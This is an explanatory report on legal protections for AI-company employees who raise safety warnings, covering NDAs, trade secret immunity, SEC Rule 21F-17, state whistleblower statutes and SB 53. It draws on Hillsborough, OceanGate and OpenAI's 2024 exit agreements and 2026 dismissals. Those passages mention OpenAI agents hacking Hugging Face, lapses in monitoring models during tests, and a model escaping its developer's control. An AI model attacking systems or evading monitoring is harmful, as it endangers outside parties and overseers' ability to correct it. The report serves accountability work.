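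SB 16 also bars a department from using attorney-client privilege to withhold facts that its lawyers discovered in an investigation, if the record falls within the disclosure law. No similar statute covers AI companies' investigations.

### What police departments learn from lawsuits

Police departments can also learn about their officers' conduct from lawsuits. For *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz used interviews and reports by outside monitors to examine how 26 law enforcement agencies handled this information. Most made little use of it. Some did not track which officers were sued or what the suits alleged, and others had tracking systems that failed or that staff undermined. Many of these agencies had outside monitors pressing them to improve, so the typical American department probably made even less use of such information.

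*What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) examines five departments that tried to learn from suits against them: the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department and the police in Portland, Seattle, Denver and Chicago. Through lawsuits, they learned of incidents that their complaint systems had missed, because many people who sue never file a complaint. Some distrust the police, and some have lawyers who advise them not to give a statement. Discovery also produced testimony and documents that internal investigators had not obtained. In Portland, officials noticed several claims about officers entering homes without warrants. The city trained officers on the law, and such claims became less common.

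That improvement could have had other causes, and evidence from five unusually attentive departments cannot show what would happen elsewhere. Lawsuits are also a slow and uneven source of warnings, because a case may take years and a person with a minor injury or a criminal record may struggle to find a lawyer. Schwartz argues that departments should combine lawsuits with complaints and other reports, because each reveals incidents that the others miss.

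The cost of lawsuits does not force police departments to examine why they lose. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), Schwartz collected payment records from 44 large jurisdictions for 2006 to 2011 and found that officers personally paid 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs received in civil rights cases. Their employers or insurers paid the rest, and in many cities the money does not come out of the police budget.

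### Hillsborough and the police statements

In Britain, South Yorkshire Police used a review of its officers' accounts to weaken the evidence against the force. A crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield on 15 April 1989 killed 97 Liverpool football fans, after the police let a large crowd into the ground without closing a tunnel that led to pens already full. The force collected written accounts from its officers and had its lawyers review them before sending them to West Midlands Police, which was investigating the disaster, and to a public inquiry led by a judge, Lord Justice Taylor.

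The IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, later compared the versions. The force had amended 327 accounts, about a quarter of the total. In 85 of them it changed only spelling, grammar or style. Peter Metcalf, a solicitor advising the force, made 172 suggestions, which ranged from correcting typing errors to replacing "panic" with "extreme urgency". A cut he suggested to the end of one account removed an officer's observation that no senior officer seemed to be directing the police at the end where people were dying.

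The force said it was removing opinion and comment, but it did so inconsistently. It removed or softened criticism of senior officers or police command in 63 accounts and left it in 49. On two subjects it was thorough:

| Subject | Accounts changed | Accounts left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of senior officers or command | 63 | 49 |
| Problems with communications | 40 | At least 80 |
| Plans to close the tunnel, or past closures | 5 | 0 |
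| Police responsibility for safety in the pens | 8 | 0 |

The last two mattered most to the force's defence, because its lawyers were arguing that the police were not responsible for the pens. In an earlier court case, the force had argued that they were, to charge football clubs for its services. A 200-word passage was removed from one inspector's account of how he monitored the pens, including occasions when he had controlled the flow of people into the tunnel. Colleagues regarded him as among the most experienced at that end of the ground.

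At least one officer tried to warn the outside investigators, West Midlands Police. The IOPC's *How WMP responded to being told accounts were being amended* quotes a memo about an officer who telephoned the force, upset about a significant change to his account. A detective told him that this was an "accepted procedure" and that the inquiry knew about it. Using an outside force did not make the investigation independent enough. The IOPC's *New Hillsborough report* (2025) found evidence that two senior West Midlands officers had favoured South Yorkshire Police.

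Despite the changes, Taylor concluded that the main cause was a failure of police control, as the IOPC's *Hillsborough investigation* notes. But the police also blamed drunken and ticketless fans, and an inquest in 1991 recorded the deaths as accidental. The authorities overturned that verdict only after an independent panel examined previously secret documents in 2012. A second inquest found in 2016 that the victims had been unlawfully killed.

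Prosecutors charged Metcalf and two retired officers with perverting the course of justice, but the trial collapsed in May 2021. The judge ruled that Taylor's inquiry was not a "course of public justice" because it had no statutory basis, according to Irish Legal News' *Trial of three men over aftermath of Hillsborough disaster collapses*. He also found that the men had no legal obligation to give the inquiry full and frank information, as the IOPC (2021) acknowledged. For similar reasons, the IOPC decided that none of the officers would have faced a misconduct case for amending the accounts, though it found that one would have had a case to answer for allegedly putting undue pressure on colleagues who refused to change theirs.

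### A duty of candour for officials

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or "Hillsborough Law", would create that obligation. AP (2026) reported that the House of Commons approved it unanimously in July 2026, after a dispute over how it would apply to the intelligence services. The House of Lords held its first main debate on the bill on 1 September. The bill had apparently not become law by 26 November, when UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed a Lords text from October as the current version.

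Public authorities and officials would have to tell an inquiry if their actions might be relevant to it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). If the inquiry directed them to help, they would have to provide relevant information, point out what was especially significant and correct errors or omissions, without favouring their own position. Anyone who broke the duty in order to obstruct the inquiry could go to prison for up to two years. Recklessness would be enough for a conviction if they broke the duty to provide information.

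The duty covers coroners' investigations and non-statutory inquiries set up by ministers, like Taylor's. A force that knowingly cut an inspector's account of closing the tunnel would probably breach the duty. But the bill keeps an exemption for legally privileged information, so the legal advice behind such a cut could stay secret. According to Vaz in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the government also plans to extend the duty to investigations of police misconduct.

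Some private companies would have the same duty. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a contractor whose faulty software seriously affects the public, as happened when the Post Office prosecuted branch managers over false losses reported by its Horizon accounting system. An AI company that supplied a public authority directly could also have this duty. But the duty of candour would apply only once an inquiry or investigation existed, so it would not require a company to disclose an engineer's warning before the system had harmed anyone.

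## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and their limits

Police departments could keep their records secret under statutes such as New York's section 50-a, but a private company has to arrange most of its own secrecy, usually through contracts that employees sign when they join or leave. If a former employee reveals confidential information anyway, the company can sue for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, or both.

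### What a company can forbid

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company and wants to reveal that it skipped half of its planned safety tests to meet a launch date. An NDA probably forbids this, because the test plan is confidential. If a newspaper later publishes the plan, the NDA usually stops covering it. A non-disparagement clause can still forbid the engineer from criticising the company, even truthfully, because truth is a defence to defamation but not to breach of contract.

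A trade secret claim would be weaker here, since a competitor gains little from knowing that the company skipped tests. It would be much stronger if the engineer backed up the warning with details of how the company built the model. Those details may also convince an expert that the danger is real.

If someone breaks an agreement to stay silent, a court can award damages and order them to stop talking. Companies often struggle to prove what a criticism cost them, so some contracts set the damages in advance or make severance pay conditional on silence. Many contracts also require disputes to go to private arbitration. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, to stop promoting her memoir about the company because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement. The order did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book.

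Trade secret law gives companies stronger remedies. The U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court and, in extraordinary cases, lets a judge have the material seized before the defendant has been heard. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the judge can also award extra damages of up to twice the ordinary amount and make the defendant pay the company's legal fees.

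Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. The U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for taking them to benefit a foreign government, and the next section sets a maximum of 10 years for ordinary theft. But to convict someone of ordinary theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. An employee who only wanted to warn people would probably not fit that description. The company's civil claim does not require such a motive.

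### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

SEC Rule 21F-17 has limited confidentiality agreements since 2011. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It exempts agreements that cover information from privileged communications or from a lawyer's work for a client.

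The SEC first enforced Rule 21F-17 in 2015, against KBR, the military contractor in the privilege dispute over Iraq contracts. KBR had made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs for discussing the interview without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had silenced, but KBR agreed to change it and pay a penalty. *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower, gives the amount as $130,000.

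The SEC has since brought many cases over separation agreements, according to *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17*, a review of the settlements. The agency has also used the rule against financial firms whose agreements restricted their clients. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, points out that the rule's words "no person" could seemingly apply to anyone. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. An AI company therefore cannot assume it is exempt just because it is privately held.

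The rule's main limit for safety warnings is that it covers only reports of possible securities violations. Releasing a dangerous model does not in itself break securities law. If the company had told investors that the model passed tests that were never run, an employee could report that as a possible fraud, and the rule would apply. The rule would not stop the company from enforcing an NDA over a report to a different agency.

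### Immunity for confidential disclosures of trade secrets

Congress created a broader protection in 2016, when it also gave companies the right to bring trade secret cases in federal court. Under section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code, an individual is immune from civil and criminal liability under every federal and state trade secret law for a disclosure that the individual makes:

- in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law; or
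- in a complaint or other document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

A person who sues an employer for retaliation over such a report can also give the trade secret to their lawyer and use it in the case. They must file any document containing it under seal and cannot otherwise disclose it without a court order.

The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer in that contract to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer cannot collect the extra damages or legal fees from an employee it did not notify, but it can still sue for ordinary damages.

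The conditions exclude several kinds of safety warning. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous but lawful has no "suspected violation of law" to report. SB 53 helps when a large developer has ignored its own safety framework. A company can also use the word "solely" to argue that the employee had another motive, such as revenge or publicity. The statute does not excuse unlawful access, so an employee who breaks into a restricted system to find evidence can still be liable for the break-in.

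The immunity also covers only liability under trade secret laws. A company could sue over the same disclosure for breach of an NDA, and the employee would then need a different defence. The immunity itself does not stop the company from dismissing the employee either.

Even someone who meets the conditions may have to go through part of a lawsuit to prove it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade secret claim, citing the immunity. The court refused because it did not yet have evidence about what he had taken or how he planned to use it.

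### Clauses that courts will not enforce

The U.S. Congress has directly restricted NDAs and non-disparagement clauses in one area, disputes over sexual assault or sexual harassment. The *Speak Out Act* (2022) stops courts from enforcing these clauses in such disputes if the parties agreed to them before the dispute arose. A clause in a later settlement can still be valid, and employers can still protect trade secrets. Because the Act covers only these disputes, it does not help an engineer who wants to warn about a model, but it shows that Congress can make such clauses unenforceable without rewriting employment law.

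Judges can also refuse to enforce a contract term if a public policy clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it. They are most willing to do this when the term keeps information from the authorities. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), a federal appeals court barred a drug company from enforcing settlements that forbade employees to talk to the agency investigating it for sexual harassment. The court reasoned that the agency could not protect workers if employers could buy witnesses' silence.

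Employees who take more documents than they need have a weaker case. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a subsidiary of the defence contractor General Dynamics, copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files before suing the subsidiary for allegedly defrauding the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether public policy could ever excuse such a breach, but said an employee would at least have to justify why taking the documents was reasonably necessary. An AI evaluator who takes one test report is therefore in a better position than one who downloads a whole project folder.

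California has gone further than Congress. Since 2022, its law has barred separation agreements from restricting whom people can tell about unlawful acts in the workplace. That could help someone who wants to describe illegal retaliation to a journalist, though it would not cover a dangerous but lawful decision to release a model.

The table gives the usual position in the United States for an employee who wants to pass on confidential information about a dangerous AI model:

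| Recipient | May the warning lawfully go there? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Usually, if the employee suspects a violation of law and reports in confidence | Protection is weaker if the danger breaks no law |
| Legislator | Probably, on the same conditions | The SEC rule does not apply, and a public hearing is not confidential |
| Outside safety group | Usually only with the company's permission | The group is neither a government official nor an attorney |
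| Journalist | Usually not | No immunity for trade secrets, and a non-disparagement clause can cover even public facts |

An employee could argue that a safety group that forwards a warning to a regulator is an "indirect" route to an official. Relying on this argument would be risky, because the disclosure must also be confidential and made solely to report a violation. Talking to a lawyer first is safer, because the immunity explicitly covers it.

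### OpenAI's exit agreements

The exit agreements that Vox revealed in May 2024 barred departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to the Vox article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their equity, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

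This threat was more powerful than the threat of an ordinary lawsuit. A company that sues a former employee has to persuade a judge, and the publicity may spread the criticism. OpenAI's documents suggested that it could cancel the equity and leave the employee to sue. Gizmodo reported that some departing employees had only a week to decide.

When Altman apologised, he said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. But his signature was reportedly on some of the documents containing it. He may have signed them without reading them closely.

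OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed its exit documents. It also dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard documents and released most former employees from those terms. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) reports that they alleged the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required employees to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up whistleblower awards. If so, the agreements resembled others for which the SEC had already fined companies. OpenAI says it has corrected the agreements.

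Members of Congress wanted evidence of that. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman to explain what had changed, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Five other senators had noted in July, in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and rules against retaliation, and had asked whether it followed these practices itself.

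The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. Press coverage led OpenAI to drop the non-disparagement terms in about a week, before the complaint became public. No one can know how many former employees withheld safety warnings while the terms were in force, because anyone who obeyed the agreement could not mention that it existed.

### The dismissals of October 2026

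Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and two of them say the company objected to how they dealt with outside safety experts. None of the three had refused to sign anything, unlike the employees who left in 2024.

Balesni wanted to preserve humans' ability to read a model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes while working through a problem. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one at OpenAI. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets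 before sharing it, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation syndicated in the Hindustan Times.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

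On 1 September a technology news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Security staff had the three unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. California law generally forbids employers to ask for access to personal messages, but they may ask for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

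In its first statement, quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express (2026) reproduces that statement in full. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

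The researchers deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Each describes a different explanation for the dismissal:

- Korbak says he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without any details. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says the company blamed her for opening an executive's email. By her account in the Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it, and she reported the mistake to the executive immediately.

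OpenAI has partly disputed these explanations. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at once. This is some evidence of a pretext, but one investigation can uncover different misconduct by different people. The reasons are also hard to judge because only one side has described them in detail.

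OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it or which policy they are accused of breaking. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is normal, but it is a weaker reason here because Balesni invited the company to write to the three researchers with its specific concerns. They say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI would have a better reason for silence if describing the information might reveal a trade secret, but it could still name the policy.

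In their letter, the researchers wrote that their remaining colleagues no longer knew what they could discuss with outside experts. A similar dispute had arisen in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Anthropic set clearer rules when it gave METR staff access to its offices and systems in October 2026. It told employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures.

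### Congress and the law after the dismissals

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Their letter also cited The New York Times for an earlier warning, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left this exchange out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

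Such a letter has no legal force. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and Democrats will control the committees of both chambers from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). A subpoena could reveal the reasons for the dismissals without the researchers having to sue. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and the safeguards around its tests, not over the dismissals (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No lawsuit by the researchers appears to have become public by early December.

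If the three sued, the limits on NDAs and trade secret claims would not help them much. OpenAI dismissed them but has not publicly accused them in court of taking trade secrets, so there is no claim for the federal immunity to defeat. The immunity would also fit poorly with messages to METR or Greenblatt, who are not government officials. Rule 21F-17 does not apply on the known facts, because nobody has reported that the three were communicating with the SEC, and the Speak Out Act covers a different subject.

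SB 53 is more promising. It covers safety staff involved in incident response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and both raised concerns inside the company about losing the ability to monitor models. Those internal warnings could qualify for protection if the researchers reasonably believed that the danger met the Act's standard. Their conversations with outside groups would not qualify, because the Act does not list such groups as recipients of protected reports.

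A court might therefore have to separate two things the researchers did as part of the same work. OpenAI may have broken the law if it dismissed Balesni for urging executives to keep models readable, but it may not have if it dismissed him for discussing the same proposal with Greenblatt. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that the Act would have left many well-known AI insiders unprotected, either because of their jobs or because they caught a problem before it did serious harm.

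### OceanGate and David Lochridge

An employee who takes a warning to a recipient the law favours can still lose the dispute. David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which was building the submersible Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 he gave the company a report on the vessel's safety problems. He was particularly worried that OceanGate had not properly tested the carbon-fibre hull for flaws, and that the viewport's maker had certified it for only about a third of the planned depth. OceanGate dismissed him.

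Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many whistleblower cases, and it passed his safety concerns to the Coast Guard. OceanGate then sued him and his wife, accusing him of breaking his confidentiality agreement and misappropriating trade secrets. He denied the accusations and countersued for wrongful dismissal.

The federal immunity already existed and could have protected what Lochridge told OSHA in confidence about suspected violations. But he would have had to pay lawyers to argue the point, and the immunity would not have ended the contract claim. About eight months after he complained, an OSHA caseworker told him that the agency had not started investigating and had 11 cases ahead of his. He and OceanGate settled in late 2018, before the company had to prove that he had revealed a trade secret, and he withdrew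 his complaint.

Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board. By then OceanGate had replaced the hull that Lochridge criticised, so the disaster does not prove that every defect he reported was real. But the new hull was also carbon fibre, and no independent body had certified the vessel. In 2025 Coast Guard investigators concluded that the deaths were preventable and that the government had missed a chance to intervene because it handled Lochridge's complaint slowly.

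## American laws protecting employees who report to government

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces more than 20 federal whistleblower statutes. Each covers a particular industry or subject, and none is a general whistleblower law for private employees. An AI evaluator who warns the government is therefore protected only if a federal or state law covers that particular warning.

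Agencies and courts decide most retaliation claims by asking six things:

- Does the law cover this person?
- Does it protect reports on this subject?
- Was the person sure enough, and for good enough reasons?
- Did the report go to someone the law lists?
- Did the report contribute to the punishment?
- What can the person recover?

If the law does not cover the person reporting, the subject of the report or its recipient, the claim fails even if the employer admits acting because of the report. News coverage tends to focus on the employer's motive. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Tech Policy Press, the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. A court would examine that dispute only if some statute protected her objections.

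### Aviation, nuclear power and vehicles

Many later laws use the procedure in the aviation statute, which Congress passed in 2000. An employee files a complaint with the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, and must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. That standard is higher than the "more likely than not" standard in most civil cases but lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

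| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff of airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors | Staff of plant operators and their contractors | Staff of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers |
| What they may report | Breaches of aviation safety law | Breaches of nuclear safety law, and some specific safety concerns | Defects, and breaches of safety or reporting rules |
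| Deadline to complain | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| Lawsuit if the Labor Department is slow | No | After a year | After 210 days |

The vehicle law would suit AI safety staff best because it covers dangerous defects even when they break no specific rule. It can protect an engineer at a carmaker who reports that the driver-assistance software misses pedestrians at night, but no comparable federal law protects an engineer who reports an equally dangerous flaw in a chatbot.

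Courts have also read the nuclear law broadly. In *Bechtel Construction v. Secretary of Labor* (1995), a federal appeals court protected a carpenter who had disagreed with his foreman about how to check tools for radioactive contamination. The court distinguished his specific, repeated concerns from general questions about safety. That distinction could help employees of AI companies only if a similar statute covered them.

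### Fraud laws and the choice of recipient

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, some other kinds of fraud, or breaches of SEC rules. Like SEC Rule 21F-17, it does not help an AI employee who reports only that a model is dangerous.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court decided in 2014 that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

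The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers employees who report securities law violations a better remedy than Sarbanes-Oxley does. They can go straight to federal court, usually have six years to do so, and can recover double back pay. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, they must file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days and can recover ordinary back pay.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that employees can use Dodd-Frank's stronger remedy for retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, said it had dismissed him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. An SEC rule treated internal reports as sufficient under Dodd-Frank, but the Court rejected that reading because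 the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

Somers lost his claim because he had reported only within the company, as most companies ask their staff to do. The ruling gives an employee with evidence of securities fraud a reason to contact the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time.

The Court was more helpful to employees in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which held that whistleblowers suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act need not prove that their employer intended to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards and said it was cutting jobs. A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit overturned the verdict, ruling that he had to prove UBS intended to retaliate.

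The Supreme Court unanimously held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not require proof of retaliatory intent. Murray had to show that his report contributed to his dismissal, and UBS then had to show that it would have dismissed him even without the report. Requiring proof of intent would have defeated many good claims, because managers rarely write down a wish to punish someone. An employer can also retaliate without malice, for instance by dismissing an evaluator because the evaluator's reports are delaying a launch.

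In 2025, 13 years after Murray's dismissal, the Second Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. The appeals court thought this let jurors find against UBS without deciding that Murray's report had actually influenced the decision.

### State laws on violations and dangers

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, matters most to AI companies because so many have their headquarters there. It protects employees who report internally or to government if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law. It does not protect contractors or cover reports of dangers that break no law.

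The California Supreme Court has made it easier to win claims under section 1102.5, which allows damages and the winner's legal fees. In 2022 it ruled in the case of Wallen Lawson, an employee of the paint company PPG who reported that his supervisor had told him to mix the wrong tints into slow-selling paint so that a shop could not return it. The court held that an employee need only show that a report contributed to the punishment, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). In 2023 the court added that a report can qualify even if its recipient already knows the information, which helps an AI evaluator who tells managers about test results they have already seen.

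Under a 2023 California law, courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected conduct, but the employer can rebut the presumption (California Legislature, 2023). Employees who complain to the state's Labor Commissioner instead of suing must generally do so within a year, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

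New York protects more people and more kinds of report. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has also covered former employees and individual contractors. It protects them when they report a violation of law or an activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before 2022, it protected employees only if there was an actual violation that also created such a danger.

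New York requires a person to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The statute waives this requirement if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, the person reasonably expects a supervisor to destroy evidence, or the supervisor already knows and will not act. People who win their cases can recover their job, lost pay and legal fees, plus punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously. Close cases may be harder to win than in California, because the New York statute does not require the employer to prove its innocent explanation by clear and convincing evidence.

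New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower protection of its own because lawmakers dropped it from an early version. The omission matters less than it would in California because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects staff and contractors who report violations of law. Failing to report a safety incident as the RAISE Act requires will become such a violation when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

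Illinois's general whistleblower statute also protects employees who warn about an employer's activity in the "good faith belief" that it poses a substantial and specific danger, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. They can therefore claim protection without relying on the state's 2026 frontier AI law. The general statute also covers reports of violations, including breaches of the duties that the AI law creates.

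### SB 53: violations and catastrophic risks

California's SB 53 made some previously lawful conduct illegal. A large frontier developer, one with over $500 million in annual revenue, now breaks the law if it ignores its published safety framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Any employee who finds evidence of these violations, whether a safety researcher, an accountant or a salesperson, may report them under section 1102.5.

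Second, SB 53 protects some warnings about danger when nobody has broken the law. Only "covered employees", the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, may give them. The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk. The law's definition, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model:

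- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the term might include everyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can count as a critical safety incident if the theft causes loss of property. A court could instead limit the term to the team that deals with catastrophic risks. The company must give covered employees a notice of their rights, which will show whom it thinks the law covers, but someone who gets no notice may still be covered.

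A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem, according to the text published by FindLaw. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, although companies send their incident reports there. Section 1102.5 protects an evaluator who reports a violation to that office, but one who reports only a danger should write to the attorney general instead.

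Section 1102.5 protects a report even if making it was part of the employee's job. The SB 53 provision lacks that wording, although it covers only employees whose jobs involve safety risks. An employer could argue that lawmakers left the wording out deliberately. Courts would probably resist that argument, since accepting it would leave almost nobody protected by the provision.

### Reasonable cause and a 5% chance

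To win under SB 53, a covered employee must have had "reasonable cause to believe" that the information revealed the danger. Courts applying the same phrase in section 1102.5 generally ask whether the employee really believed it and whether a reasonable person with the same information could have, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still meet the standard.

This test depends on both how well supported the employee's belief is and how likely the harm is. An evaluator may have strong evidence that a model has a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The belief is then well supported, but SB 53 doesn't specify what probability makes a danger "material" or "substantial". If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, a 5% chance gives an expected toll of 500 deaths. A court that weighed gravity together with likelihood, as the Federal Circuit did in *Chambers*, should treat that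 danger as substantial.

Another evaluator may get an odd test result and think there is a 5% chance that it means anything. This suspicion is a good reason to run more tests, but it is probably not reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. An employee who writes down the basis for an estimate can much more easily show which situation applies.

### Proof and remedies under SB 53

Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator three weeks after the evaluator reported to the attorney general, and blames poor performance. The evaluator can point to the timing and to a message in which a manager complained about the report. If this evidence persuades a court that the report contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof moves to the company, as under the aviation statute. Critical performance reviews would help the company, but much less if they were written after the report.

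The evaluator can also ask a judge for an order blocking the retaliation while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. For someone whose visa depends on the job, a quick order may help more than damages years later.

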